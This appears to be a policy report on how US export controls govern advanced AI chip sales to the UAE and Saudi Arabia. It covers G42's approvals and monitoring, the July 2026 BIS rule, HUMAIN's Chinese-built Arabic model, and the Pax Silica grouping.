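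G42 had worked with Chinese companies on AI research and used Huawei equipment, which made a licence harder to get. In December 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, said it was dropping its Chinese partners, partly because the United States was ahead in AI (Fortune, 2023). G42 then removed the Huawei equipment and moved work onto Microsoft's cloud, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*.

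Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, and its president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board, according to Fortune's *Microsoft invests $1.5 billion in Emirati AI company G42* (2024). Despite its name, the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement behind the deal is between the two companies, drawn up in close consultation with the US and UAE governments, according to Microsoft (2024). It sets binding standards for cybersecurity, export controls, data protection and responsible AI, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*.

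TNW adds that the deal gave Microsoft the right to audit how G42 uses the technology. Microsoft therefore took on part of an export inspector's job. It has good reason to audit carefully, since it could lose its own export licences after a scandal. But as G42's investor and supplier, it also has a financial interest in finding no problems.

The concessions brought results. In the second half of 2024, after a long approval process, G42's cloud subsidiary Core42 received a supercomputer built with H100 chips, according to Middle East AI News.

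### The 2025 framework and the first large approval

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have limited the UAE much more tightly. It capped most countries, including the UAE, at the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s through 2027, with larger allowances for companies that met security conditions. Exporters would have had to start complying on 15 May 2025, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. The Trump administration dropped the rule two days earlier, but BIS did not formally repeal it until November 2026.

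That same week in May, President Trump visited Abu Dhabi, and the two governments announced a framework for cooperation on AI. American media widely reported that it would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year until 2027, and possibly until 2030. According to Middle East AI News, American companies must manage 80% of the computing power, which leaves up to 100,000 chips a year for G42. For every dollar the UAE spends on data centres in the region, it must also invest a dollar in AI infrastructure in the United States. (The UAE had separately pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the US economy over ten years.)

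The framework's main project is a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. Its first part, Stargate UAE, is a 1-gigawatt cluster that G42 is developing with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. One UAE Embassy page says the first 200 megawatts will be ready in 2026, but another, *Pax Silica and UAE-US Partnerships*, says 500 megawatts.

American companies got chips for the UAE before G42 did. In September 2025 the Commerce Department licensed Microsoft to ship more than 60,000 Nvidia chips there under "stringent" safeguards, Fortune (2025) reported. In October it approved exports to the UAE for other American firms, such as Oracle, but not for G42, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025). G42 responded that its security was good enough for it to own the chips itself.

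On 19 November 2025, the US Commerce Department approved chip purchases by G42 and the Saudi company HUMAIN. According to *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (Soliman 2026), "both companies" can buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. It is unclear from this wording whether they share that limit or each have their own, but TNW treats it as G42's own allowance. The first advanced chips had arrived by May 2026.

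Even 35,000 chips would use only a small part of the campus's full 5 gigawatts. Hancock (2026), in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*, describes a Saudi project with about 27,000 chips and up to 84 megawatts of power, or roughly 3.1 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, 35,000 chips would use about 109 megawatts, and 5 gigawatts could power some 1.6 million. G42 and its partners therefore need American permission for many years, even if they receive one large approval.

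### What G42 monitors

G42 runs its American chips in what it calls a Regulated Technology Environment, a set of physical, technical and staffing controls for its data centres. The company said the environment was approved under Commerce Department and BIS guidelines, GulfTech News reported. The State Department called it "already operational" after a US–UAE meeting in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026).

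The controls draw on American standards. G42 says they align with the principles of NIST SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls that US federal agencies use for their computer systems. The catalogue includes locks, access rights, staff vetting and logs. Aligning with its principles is a weaker commitment than having an outside assessor check every control. The data centres also use encryption that meets FIPS 140-2, a US government standard that FIPS 140-3 has since replaced.

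Semafor reports that G42 screens customers, workers and visitors, and does not let Chinese nationals work at the sites. It keeps the servers separate from the cameras and cooling systems, so that someone who hacks a camera can't use it to reach the chips. It also watches for changes in computing use that might suggest a customer is training a model large enough to raise national-security concerns.

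In February 2026 G42 announced plans to add a "common operating picture", a shared record of where the American chips are and who is using them. According to G42, the system would verify each chip's location and physical control, show whether its use is authorised, and track computing down to single tokens.

G42's announcement does not specify how the company would verify where its chips are. One common proposal is to time a chip's response to a signed message. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that responds to a server in Abu Dhabi within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,000 kilometres. Beijing is almost 6,000 kilometres away, so a response from there would take at least about 60 milliseconds. The test is cheap and hard to cheat, as long as nobody has extracted the chip's secret key.

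It is harder to know what the chips are used for. A count of tokens might show that a customer processed ten billion of them overnight, but not whether the customer was translating contracts or writing malware. A log of the text would show this, but anyone with access to the log could also read an Emirati ministry's questions to its chatbot. G42 has promised only to track the "integrity, origin, and authorized application" of the work, which could mean either counting tokens or logging text.

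The system would also depend on knowing who the customers really are. If a Chinese company rented chips through a subsidiary in Singapore and G42's screening missed the owner, the record would show both the customer and its work as authorised.

Accounts differ on who would see the record. G42 mentions "structured engagement channels" with regulators, which could mean periodic reports. The UAE Embassy promises "US partners" a real-time view. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, told a House committee that the record could give American policymakers "total transparency". None of the three names the agency that would receive the data.

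The embassy's claim that G42 tracks every token is probably premature, because the embassy also describes the system as a pilot. *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work* (Combs, 2026) quotes Helberg calling it a pilot "on a voluntary basis". No published rule requires the system, but at the March meeting the United States promised continued access to chips "with demonstrable security compliance", so G42 could hardly abandon the plan without risking its supply.

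### The rule of 10 July 2026

A US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule that took effect on 10 July 2026 moved the UAE out of groups D:3 (chemical and biological weapons) and D:4 (missiles) and into A:5 (Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*). Group A:5 is made up of trusted partners, including South Korea and many European states. *Major US boost for UAE* (Ata, 2026) reports that the UAE is the first Arab country in the group. BIS attributed the change to the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner and its support for US security interests, including in the war with Iran (*Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE*, 2026).

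The move to A:5 alone would have freed every buyer in the UAE from the chip licence requirement, because BIS was not enforcing it for countries in that group. The rule prevents this by keeping the requirement for the UAE and exempting a list of approved recipients. Some press reports missed this, and Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026) explains that the rule did not make chips licence-free for the whole country.

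The table shows how the rule treats different buyers. Strategic Trade Authorization (STA) is an exception that lets exporters ship many other sensitive goods, including some military items, without individual licences.

| Recipient in the UAE | Advanced AI chips | Other goods under STA | Approval ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence needed | Yes | No date set |
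| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No licence needed | Yes | No date set |
| G42 and Core42 | No licence needed | No | 6 April 2027 |
| MGX, the state-backed AI investor | Licence needed; BIS intends to review applications favourably | No | Not applicable |
| Other companies, including state-owned ones | Licence needed unless BIS adds them to the list | Only if BIS approves them for it | Not applicable |

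The exemption applies only if the final recipient and every end user are on the list. Other export rules still apply, such as those on prohibited military uses and blacklisted companies. Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) therefore advises exporters to check each party to a sale and continue their usual screening.

BIS expects only about 50 fewer licence applications a year and a paperwork saving of $950. These figures greatly understate the rule's importance, because one application can cover tens of thousands of chips. The new status also reduces the number of cases in which Emirati investors must notify the US committee that screens foreign investments, according to Latham & Watkins' *US Eases Export Controls for the UAE* (2026).

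### A ministry, G42 and a hospital company

The UAE's health ministry wants 1,000 GB300 chips for a system that reads medical scans. It can buy them without a licence, and its approval has no end date. The rule does not require it to join G42's monitoring system or report how it uses the chips.

The purchase becomes harder if the ministry hires someone else to run the system. The approval does not cover contractors or state-owned corporations, so a state-owned health company that received and used the chips would need a licence. The ministry could avoid this by hiring G42 or Microsoft. The rule also leaves open whether "government agencies of the UAE" include those of the seven emirates, so a Dubai health agency would be wise to ask BIS before ordering.

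G42 can buy the same chips without a licence, but only until 6 April 2027. The rule's introduction says that if G42 and Core42 "fail to become U.S. companies" by then, they must apply to keep their approval. The regulation itself is stricter, because the approval expires automatically on that date unless BIS gives notice otherwise. Even an American G42 would therefore be wise to get written confirmation. The rule does not address returning chips that G42 already has.

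The Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide on an application, and BIS has five more days to tell the applicant. G42 would therefore need to apply by about 2 March to be reasonably sure of an answer before its approval ends. It would also need to plan its orders around the approval's end date, because a chip that arrives on 7 April could need a licence even if G42 ordered it in January.

If a private Emirati hospital company that is not on the list wants 500 chips, its supplier can apply for an ordinary licence, or the company can ask BIS to add it to the list. The Commerce Secretary decides whether to add it, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The rule gives no role in that decision to the departments of Defense and Energy, which normally help review licence applications, and it sets no security standard that would guarantee approval.

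An Emirati company will probably find it easier to rent computing power from G42 or an American cloud provider than to buy advanced chips, since the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has traditionally not treated remote use as an export. Under the American export rule, ministries, G42 and a few American companies can own large numbers of these chips, and most other Emirati organisations will have to rent from them.

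### Would G42 become American?

In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. Another option was to set up a new company in the United States, according to TNW's account of the report. G42 had made no final decision and declined to comment. No deal appears to have followed by early December.

The July rule does not define a "U.S. company". G42 could register a company in Delaware in a few days, but that would change little if the sheikh and Abu Dhabi's funds still controlled it. Elsewhere the rule refers to "U.S.-headquartered" companies, which might allow G42 to qualify by moving its head office while keeping its owners. Selling more than half the shares to American investors would satisfy almost any definition, but would be the hardest option for Abu Dhabi to accept. The stakes that Microsoft and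 the American investment firm Silver Lake already own have evidently not been enough.

American ownership could also defeat one of the purposes of building G42. Semafor traces the company's secure data centres to the US CLOUD Act, which the UAE and other governments saw as a threat to their control over their own data. If G42 became American, a US prosecutor could serve it with a warrant for an Emirati ministry's files. The UAE could keep the most sensitive data in a separate Emirati company, but that company would need its own approval for chips.

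G42 may not need to become American, since it can apply to renew its approvals like any other company. The US government has good reasons to renew them, because American companies are building Stargate with G42 and the UAE is investing heavily in the United States. Short approvals would also keep G42 cooperative. But approvals that might last only months at a time are a serious financial risk for a company planning a campus that will take many years to build.

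Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over a scandal in November 2026. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told Hancock that G42's deals should survive his departure because they rest on agreements between governments. But members of Congress have used the affair to push for new chip-control laws, which could make the Commerce Department more cautious about renewing G42's approval.

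### Chinese access and World Liberty

The main security objection is that China could benefit from the chips. US intelligence agencies had raised concerns about G42's links to Huawei and to China's military and intelligence bodies, according to a letter from House Oversight Democrats (2026). Republican lawmakers shared the worry and objected to the Microsoft deal in 2024. Helberg told Congress that, to the best of his knowledge after thorough checks, G42 had cut its Chinese ties.

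Theft of the hardware seems fairly unlikely. A rack of 72 GB300 chips weighs more than a tonne and needs liquid cooling, and inspections or location checks would soon reveal a missing rack. Rental is a more serious problem, because until November 2026 no general export rule stopped a data centre from renting its chips to a Chinese company, as Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains.

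BIS narrowed that gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies headquartered in China more than a set amount of computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of total processing performance, which is about 760 H100s. The rule also applies if a data centre takes on such a customer after the chips have arrived. It still relies on the operator to find out who owns its customers, which is also the weak point in G42's monitoring.

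The other objection concerns President Trump's business interests. The House Oversight Democrats say in their letter that a firm belonging to Sheikh Tahnoon, who chairs G42, agreed to invest $500 million for 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. The agreement came a few months before the May 2025 chip deal. The Democrats also say that about $187 million of the first instalment went to Trump family entities, and that the investment gave two G42 executives seats on World Liberty's five-member board. MGX, which Sheikh Tahnoon also chairs, used World Liberty's digital currency to invest $2 billion in the crypto exchange Binance.

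The letter asked the Commerce Department's inspector general to find out whether these payments influenced the chip approvals. The July rule's promise to MGX renewed the criticism. Senator Elizabeth Warren called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about it, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026).

Helberg replied that the accusation assumes the UAE could not otherwise have got the technology, which he said was untrue because the United States wants to export AI chips. The record partly supports him. The Biden administration had already approved some chips for G42, and the Trump administration left the company out of its approvals in October 2025, months after the investment. Nobody has made a finding of improper conduct.

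His answer does not explain why G42 should own chips itself, when American companies could have owned and run all of them in the UAE. It also does not explain the sentence about MGX, for which the July rule gives no reason. Commerce could reduce the suspicion by publishing the criteria for its list and applying them to every Emirati company.

### Rules for chips or rules for AI?

The July rule governs hardware. It lists products and buyers, but does not regulate what a model does or how its developer tests it. With 35,000 GB300s, each sustaining about a quadrillion (10^15) operations a second in training, G42 could reach the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 operations in a little over three days. If G42 offered such a model in Europe, EU rules would require the company to evaluate it, which the July rule would not.

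Some of the other conditions do cover how AI is used. The agreement with Microsoft covers responsible AI, and G42 monitors its data centres for customers who may be training very large models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's November rule also distinguishes between uses. According to the bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the licence requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media, because they do not pose the same security threat. But the same rule removed the export control on model weights that the Diffusion Rule had created, so American policy on AI exports now relies even more on controlling chips.

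The conditions mainly protect the United States from China and offer very little protection to people in the UAE. The interior ministry can buy chips without a licence and use them for surveillance, and G42's monitoring system, even if it worked perfectly, would detect only Chinese users and violations of export law. American officials would have no reason to object to the surveillance unless the ministry broke one of the remaining export rules.

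Washington could also require G42 to have its most capable models tested for dangerous abilities before release, and enforce this by refusing to renew the company's approval. This would probably be the strongest lever any government has over AI development in the Gulf. The obstacle is that US federal law does not require such tests of OpenAI or Google, so Abu Dhabi could reasonably ask why its company should face a stricter rule than its American partners.

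## Saudi Arabia between American chips and Chinese technology

G42 gave up its Chinese suppliers to get American chips. In November 2025, Saudi Arabia's main AI company, HUMAIN, won approval for as many chips as G42, although Huawei equipment remained in the Saudi mobile network and Chinese cloud services still ran in Riyadh. Ten months later, HUMAIN released an Arabic language model that a Chinese company had built for it.

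The Public Investment Fund (PIF), the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, set up HUMAIN in May 2025. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs the company, which builds data centres, rents out computing power and sells AI models. PIF was the sole owner until the state oil company Aramco bought 49% for $2.6 billion, according to Arab News' *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain* (2026). That price values HUMAIN at about $5.3 billion. The main technology partners that Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026) lists are all American, and include Nvidia, Amazon's cloud business, AMD, Cisco, Microsoft and xAI.

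### HUMAIN's chip approval

The United States and Saudi Arabia signed a Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership on 18 November 2025, when the crown prince visited the White House. *Trump's AI thaw*, an analysis for the European Council on Foreign Relations, calls it a memorandum of understanding that gives Saudi Arabia access to advanced American AI systems, with safeguards. During the same visit, the kingdom raised its pledged spending in the United States from $600 billion to $1 trillion, according to The American Bazaar.

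A day later, the U.S. Department of Commerce authorised G42 and HUMAIN to buy "the equivalent of up to 35,000" GB300s (*Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*). Pietsch (2025) reported in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* that this limit applied to each company separately. ECFR's figure of "hundreds of thousands" of chips a year for the two countries is far higher and probably reflects what the governments had discussed rather than what Commerce had licensed.

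Both companies must meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which Commerce did not spell out. In January 2026, a Middle East Institute memo was still urging the department to publish them. HUMAIN may have to screen its customers and report where its chips are, as G42 does, but outsiders can't confirm this. The statement also does not mention Huawei or China, so any promise by HUMAIN to avoid Huawei equipment is not in the published terms.

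Washington had already tried to discourage purchases of Chinese AI chips. In May 2025 the Commerce Department said that using Huawei's Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violated US export controls, Fortune (2025) reported. The department soon softened this to a warning that using the chips risked a violation. HUMAIN's announced data centres use American chips in any case.

Saudi Arabia has not received the UAE's licence exemption. In January 2025, King & Spalding listed it among the destinations in country groups that need licences for advanced chips, and BIS was still enforcing that requirement in July 2026, according to the Federal Register. Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026) noted that no other Middle Eastern state, including Israel, had the UAE's new status. Elon Musk's xAI, which has agreed to build computing capacity with HUMAIN, can therefore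 send chips to its subsidiary in Abu Dhabi without a licence but would need one to send them to Riyadh. No offer of similar treatment for Saudi Arabia had become public by early December 2026.

### What arrived in 2026

The clearest delivery of American chips in 2026 came from AMD, Nvidia's main American rival. TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that the three companies announced at the end of August that systems with AMD's MI355X chips were running in Saudi Arabia and serving customers there and abroad. The number of chips involved is unclear.

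Nvidia's chips have been slower to appear. In May 2025 Nvidia said HUMAIN would start with a supercomputer of 18,000 GB300s, and that November HUMAIN announced a three-year plan for up to 600,000 Nvidia chips in Saudi Arabia and the United States. The plan it announced in October 2026 was for about 27,000, or less than 5% of that number. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) gives the schedule:

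- About 6,000 B300 chips, using 14 megawatts, from the last quarter of 2026.
- About 21,000 of the newer Vera Rubin chips, using 70 megawatts, in 2027, subject to final agreements.

An unnamed American customer would get 50 of the 70 megawatts, as The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) also reported. HUMAIN did not say whether the new plan counts towards its earlier targets.

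The October plan may exceed the 2025 approval, which limits HUMAIN to the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s. According to Nvidia's published figures, a Vera Rubin chip trains models about 2.3 times as fast as a GB300. At that ratio, HUMAIN's own share of some 6,000 Rubins and 6,000 B300s would equal about 20,000 GB300s, and the American customer's 15,000 Rubins would equal about 35,000 more. Commerce has not said how it calculates equivalence between chips, but either the customer or HUMAIN will probably need another licence.

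HUMAIN's borrowing also suggests that most of the computing capacity is still to come. On 8 November 2026 it signed two loans with the Saudi National Infrastructure Fund, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026). One provides up to $293 million for chips using about 25 megawatts. The other provides up to $373 million for substations and power lines that could support 1 gigawatt, forty times as much. Nexithon Technologies sees this as a bet that power connections will become scarcer than chips. A simpler explanation is that power lines take years to build and HUMAIN needs no American licence for them.

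### Huawei and Alibaba in Riyadh

Chinese technology can reach Saudi Arabia in several ways, and they create different kinds of dependence.

| | Saudi examples | What China or the supplier could cut off | New duties in Saudi law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying Chinese products and services | Huawei's mobile equipment and cloud; Alibaba's cloud | Support, spare parts, updates, sometimes the service itself | None |
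| Running Chinese models on local machines | DeepSeek at Aramco; HUMAIN's Arabic model | Future versions and technical help | None |
| Adopting Chinese rules | No clear case | Nothing | Filing, content review or local storage on the Chinese pattern |

Alibaba entered the Saudi cloud market in 2022 through a joint venture that had capital of about $238 million and opened with two data centres in Riyadh. The telecoms company STC, which PIF controls, holds the majority stake. Huawei announced in February 2023 that it would invest $400 million in a Saudi cloud region over five years, and opened the region that September.

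Saudi Arabia was already using Chinese suppliers before the American chip restrictions of late 2023, and this was one of Washington's reasons for restricting the chips. Both of the suppliers' cloud regions in the kingdom were open by then. ECFR says that Chinese suppliers moved in with AI platforms after the restrictions, which may be true of some AI products but not of the cloud regions.

Saudi state companies have also invested in Chinese AI firms. In 2022, a Saudi government-owned AI company agreed to invest about $206 million in a joint venture with SenseTime, a Chinese developer of facial recognition that was already on a US export blacklist. In May 2024, the Financial Times reported that Prosperity7, Aramco's venture fund, had joined a funding round of about $400 million for the Beijing model developer Zhipu. The fund's share did not become public. The US Commerce Department blacklisted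 Zhipu in January 2025. The investment looks more awkward since Aramco bought its stake in HUMAIN, because the company has now backed both a blacklisted Chinese developer and a buyer of licensed American chips.

Saudi Arabia continued to make agreements with Chinese firms after HUMAIN was founded. In September 2025 it signed memoranda with BOE, Kyland and Tsinghua Unigroup on displays, industrial controls and semiconductors, according to ECFR. Such memoranda do not require anyone to buy anything, and many never result in a deal.

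Saudi Arabia and the UAE have both mostly kept Chinese hardware away from their American chips and tolerated it elsewhere. *The Gulf sovereignty paradox*, a 2026 analysis of Gulf AI policy, contrasts G42's "clean break" with Huawei's continuing role in STC's 5G network, which Washington has pressed Riyadh about since 2019. This compares a company with a country and makes the two states look more different than they are. Emirati mobile operators also built 5G networks with Huawei equipment, and Alibaba opened its second Dubai data centre in October 2025. HUMAIN, a new company, had no old Huawei equipment to remove.

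### An Arabic model built in China

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers learned in training, so anyone with enough computing power can download and run the model. Aramco was running a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek in its own data centre in Dammam by early 2025.

Running a model locally keeps a user's queries private as well as their files. *The Gulf sovereignty paradox* gives the example of a national oil company that uses AI to plan its trading, whose queries would reveal its production forecasts and hedging strategies. If Aramco sent such queries to an American cloud provider, a US court could demand the logs under the CLOUD Act. If Aramco runs DeepSeek on its own servers, neither DeepSeek nor an American provider needs to see the queries.

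HUMAIN went further in September 2026 with humain-m3, which is built on MiniMax-M3, a model the Shanghai company MiniMax had released openly in June. *Saudi firm launches LLM based on Chinese AI model* (Liu, 2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that humain-m3 has 428 billion parameters and was trained further on more than a trillion tokens of Arabic text. The article describes a Saudi firm building on Chinese weights, but TradeArabia's *HUMAIN unveils frontier Arabic language model developed by MiniMax* (2026) says that HUMAIN commissioned the model and MiniMax delivered it. HUMAIN therefore seems to have paid MiniMax for development work as well as using its free weights, and may need the company again for the next version.

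By HUMAIN's own figures, the model averaged 89.4% on seven public Arabic tests. MiniMax-M3 scored about 80%, and two leading American models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, each scored about 87%, according to Wallstreetcn's *MiniMax M3“入籍”沙特，中国开源模型拿下“国家级大客户”* (2026). The two-point lead over the American models is small. More importantly, HUMAIN reached their level in Arabic three months after MiniMax-M3's release, without training a large model from scratch.

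Wallstreetcn also names Washington's suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June as a reason for governments to prefer open weights. Nobody can switch off a copy of humain-m3 that runs in Riyadh, but HUMAIN will need American licences to replace or add to the model's chips.

The UAE made a similar choice after G42 had cut its Chinese ties. In September 2025 the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi released K2 Think, a reasoning model built on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen, with G42 and the American chip company Cerebras as partners. *The Gulf sovereignty paradox* found no evident contractual barrier to this, so the American conditions on G42 apparently covered equipment and business partners but not downloaded Chinese weights. The university based the next version, in January 2026, on a model it had trained itself, so starting from Qwen had not tied it to Alibaba. A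 ministry that had built services around one model and tuned it on its own data would find switching more expensive.

### Have Chinese rules followed?

The most direct Chinese attempt to shape Arab data policy is the China–League of Arab States Cooperation Initiative on Data Security. China's foreign ministry and the Arab League's secretariat announced it on 29 March 2021. It closely follows China's own Global Initiative on Data Security of September 2020. The initiative calls on states not to use technology to damage one another's infrastructure or steal important data, and not to take data stored in another country through companies without permission. It also says that states should not make their companies bring data generated abroad home for storage, and that suppliers should not build back doors into their products.

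All of the ten states and territories covered here except Syria, which was suspended, were active members of the League at the time. The initiative is soft law, no body monitors it, and it contains nothing about AI models or algorithm filing. Its clauses on foreign data are an obvious criticism of the US CLOUD Act, but they also do not fit well with China's own National Intelligence Law, which requires Chinese organisations to assist intelligence work. A Saudi ministry could cite the initiative in a dispute with the US or China, but neither would be legally bound by it. The initiative also protects states from each other but does very little to protect citizens from surveillance by their own governments.

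If Saudi Arabia had adopted Chinese AI rules, traces should appear in its legal texts, and there are three obvious places to look.

The SDAIA register proposed in Saudi Arabia's draft Responsible AI Policy would sort AI systems by risk, while China's algorithm register is for services that could sway public opinion. A hiring tool would belong on the Saudi register, but a company in China that used one internally would generally have nothing to file.

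Saudi Arabia has filtered the internet since public access began in 1999. Its 2007 cybercrime law punishes online material that harms public order, religious values or public morals with up to five years in prison and a fine of up to 3 million riyals ($800,000). Both long predate China's rules on generative AI, and the emphasis on religion is Saudi. If SDAIA someday screens chatbots before launch, the forbidden subjects will have local origins even if the procedure resembles China's.

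China makes operators of critical infrastructure keep personal and "important" data in the country. Its internet regulator must also assess any transfer abroad of more than a million people's personal information. The Saudi transfer rules have no such threshold. Both countries' rules mention national security, but so do many others'. Since 2021 Saudi Arabia has also moved away from localisation by loosening its transfer rules and drafting a law that would let foreign courts control data in Riyadh.

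There is very little evidence that Saudi Arabia has adopted Chinese AI law. The strongest evidence is SDAIA's proposal to require approval of high-risk systems before release, which resembles China's system only in general outline.

Chinese rules might still affect the answers Saudi users get from a model. MiniMax has to meet Chinese content rules when it offers chatbots to the public in China, and it may train its models with those rules in mind. In September 2025 CAISI, the US government's testing centre, reported that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as American models did. CAISI is hardly neutral, but the result is plausible. A student in Jeddah who asks humain-m3 about China's treatment of Uyghur Muslims might get an answer close to Beijing's position, although no Saudi official decided that she should. HUMAIN has the model's weights,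 so it can test for this and retrain the model. It is unknown whether HUMAIN has done so for this subject, and the Saudi government, which has defended China's policy in Xinjiang, may not want it to.

### MiniMax as a customer

The American rule of November 2026 on remote access limits how far HUMAIN can combine American chips with Chinese technology. If HUMAIN commissioned another Arabic model and let MiniMax's engineers train it on American chips in Riyadh, it would need a licence to give them access to more computing power than roughly 200 B300 chips provide, because MiniMax has its headquarters in China. Dividing the work among several sites would not avoid the limit, which according to Morrison Foerster also covers data centres that work together as a linked group.

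The limit would hardly have affected humain-m3. According to Wallstreetcn, the model uses about 23 billion of its parameters for each token. By the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, training it on a trillion tokens takes about 1.4 × 10^23 operations. If each chip performs a quadrillion operations a second, 200 chips could finish in about eight days. Training a new model at the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 operations would take the same chips more than a year and a half. The rule would therefore make it hard for MiniMax to train its next flagship model in Riyadh, but Arabic versions of existing models would still be feasible.

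The legal position is less clear if MiniMax's staff only advise while HUMAIN's own engineers run the chips. The rule covers computing supplied "to or for" a Chinese company, and this work would be for HUMAIN. HUMAIN's unpublished licence conditions might be stricter, and asking BIS first would be sensible.

Mistakes could affect the whole kingdom. The Bureau of Industry and Security says it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export control system. Data centres that already supplied Chinese companies with more than the permitted amount have a 90-day period, ending on 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

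### Successful hedging or a delayed choice?

Saudi officials want the kingdom to deal with everyone. *The ‘Switzerland’ of AI* (Martin, 2026) reports that HUMAIN's chief executive, Tareq Amin, sees a chance for Saudi Arabia to join the United States and China as a global AI power. Al-Monitor's *Saudi Arabia taps China’s MiniMax for Arabic AI model* (2026) presents the MiniMax deal as a sign that the kingdom is deepening its Chinese ties while pursuing American partnerships.

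There is good evidence that this has worked. In November 2025 HUMAIN got the same allowance as G42, which had spent two years removing Huawei equipment and satisfying Microsoft's auditors. Nobody has publicly asked HUMAIN to become an American company, as G42 has in effect been asked to do under the July rule. The kingdom has American chips, an Arabic model of Chinese origin and a mobile network that still uses Huawei equipment. Its size also gives it leverage. *The Gulf sovereignty paradox* asks whether the Saudi relationship is too large for Washington to impose the conditions that G42 accepted.

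Saudi Arabia may only have delayed its choice between American chips and Chinese technology. A year after the approval, few Nvidia chips were confirmed to have arrived, and the kingdom has no equivalent of the UAE's exemption. BIS did not mention Huawei when it explained the UAE's new status, so the difference should not be read simply as punishment for Saudi ties to China. Still, Saudi Arabia has to apply for every large purchase, which gives Washington repeated opportunities to add conditions. In May 2024 the head of Alat, PIF's electronics manufacturer, told Bloomberg that the company would divest from China if the United States asked.

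Saudi Arabia seems to have largely settled on American chips. HUMAIN has built its plans around American hardware, and China has trouble making enough advanced AI chips for its own companies. Huawei equipment and Alibaba's cloud services are more exposed to American pressure, since Washington could make their removal a condition of the next chip licence. Replacing equipment across a national mobile network would cost far more than removing it from G42's server rooms. Chinese open-weight models are the least exposed. Washington has not publicly objected to their use in the Gulf, and it would struggle to enforce a ban on files that anyone, including American companies, can download.

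## Qatar, the UAE and Bahrain in Pax Silica

Saudi Arabia negotiates with Washington about AI mainly on its own. Qatar and the UAE have also joined Pax Silica, a US-led grouping launched in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Bahrain has signed one of the group's statements without becoming a member.

The group deals mostly with trade and industrial policy, but the US State Department also uses it to promote light regulation of AI. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who leads the initiative, listed a "pro-innovation agenda on AI" among its policy aims in January 2026. He also wanted to deregulate "in ways that are coordinated with our partners", according to the transcript in the Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026).

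### Three texts and three lists of signatories

A state joins Pax Silica by signing its declaration. Seven countries signed at the launch on 12 December 2025: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. Qatar signed on 12 January 2026, the UAE on 14 January and India in February. Ten more countries joined at a summit in Washington in June. The think tank ITIF (2026) counted 25 signatories by August.

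The group has produced two further texts, and signing one of them does not make a state a member.

| | Pax Silica Declaration | Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership | San Francisco Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 12 December 2025, with later signatures | 25 June 2026 | 15 November 2026 |
| Signatories | 25 by August 2026 | 35 | 10 |
| Qatar and the UAE | Signed | Signed | Signed |
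| Bahrain | Not a signatory in June 2026 | Signed | Not among the ten |
| Saudi Arabia | No report that it signed | No report that it signed | Not among the ten |
| EU | Signed in June 2026 | Unclear | Expected to sign later |

Press reports often confuse these lists. Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026) gives the number of members as 35, but that is the number of signatories to the Joint Statement. The same article correctly notes that Bahrain's ambassador signed the statement even though Bahrain was not a member. The heading of Digital Policy Alert's *United States, Japan, the Republic of Korea, Singapore, Netherlands, United Kingdom, Israel* includes the UAE among the countries that announced the Declaration in December 2025, a month before the UAE signed it.

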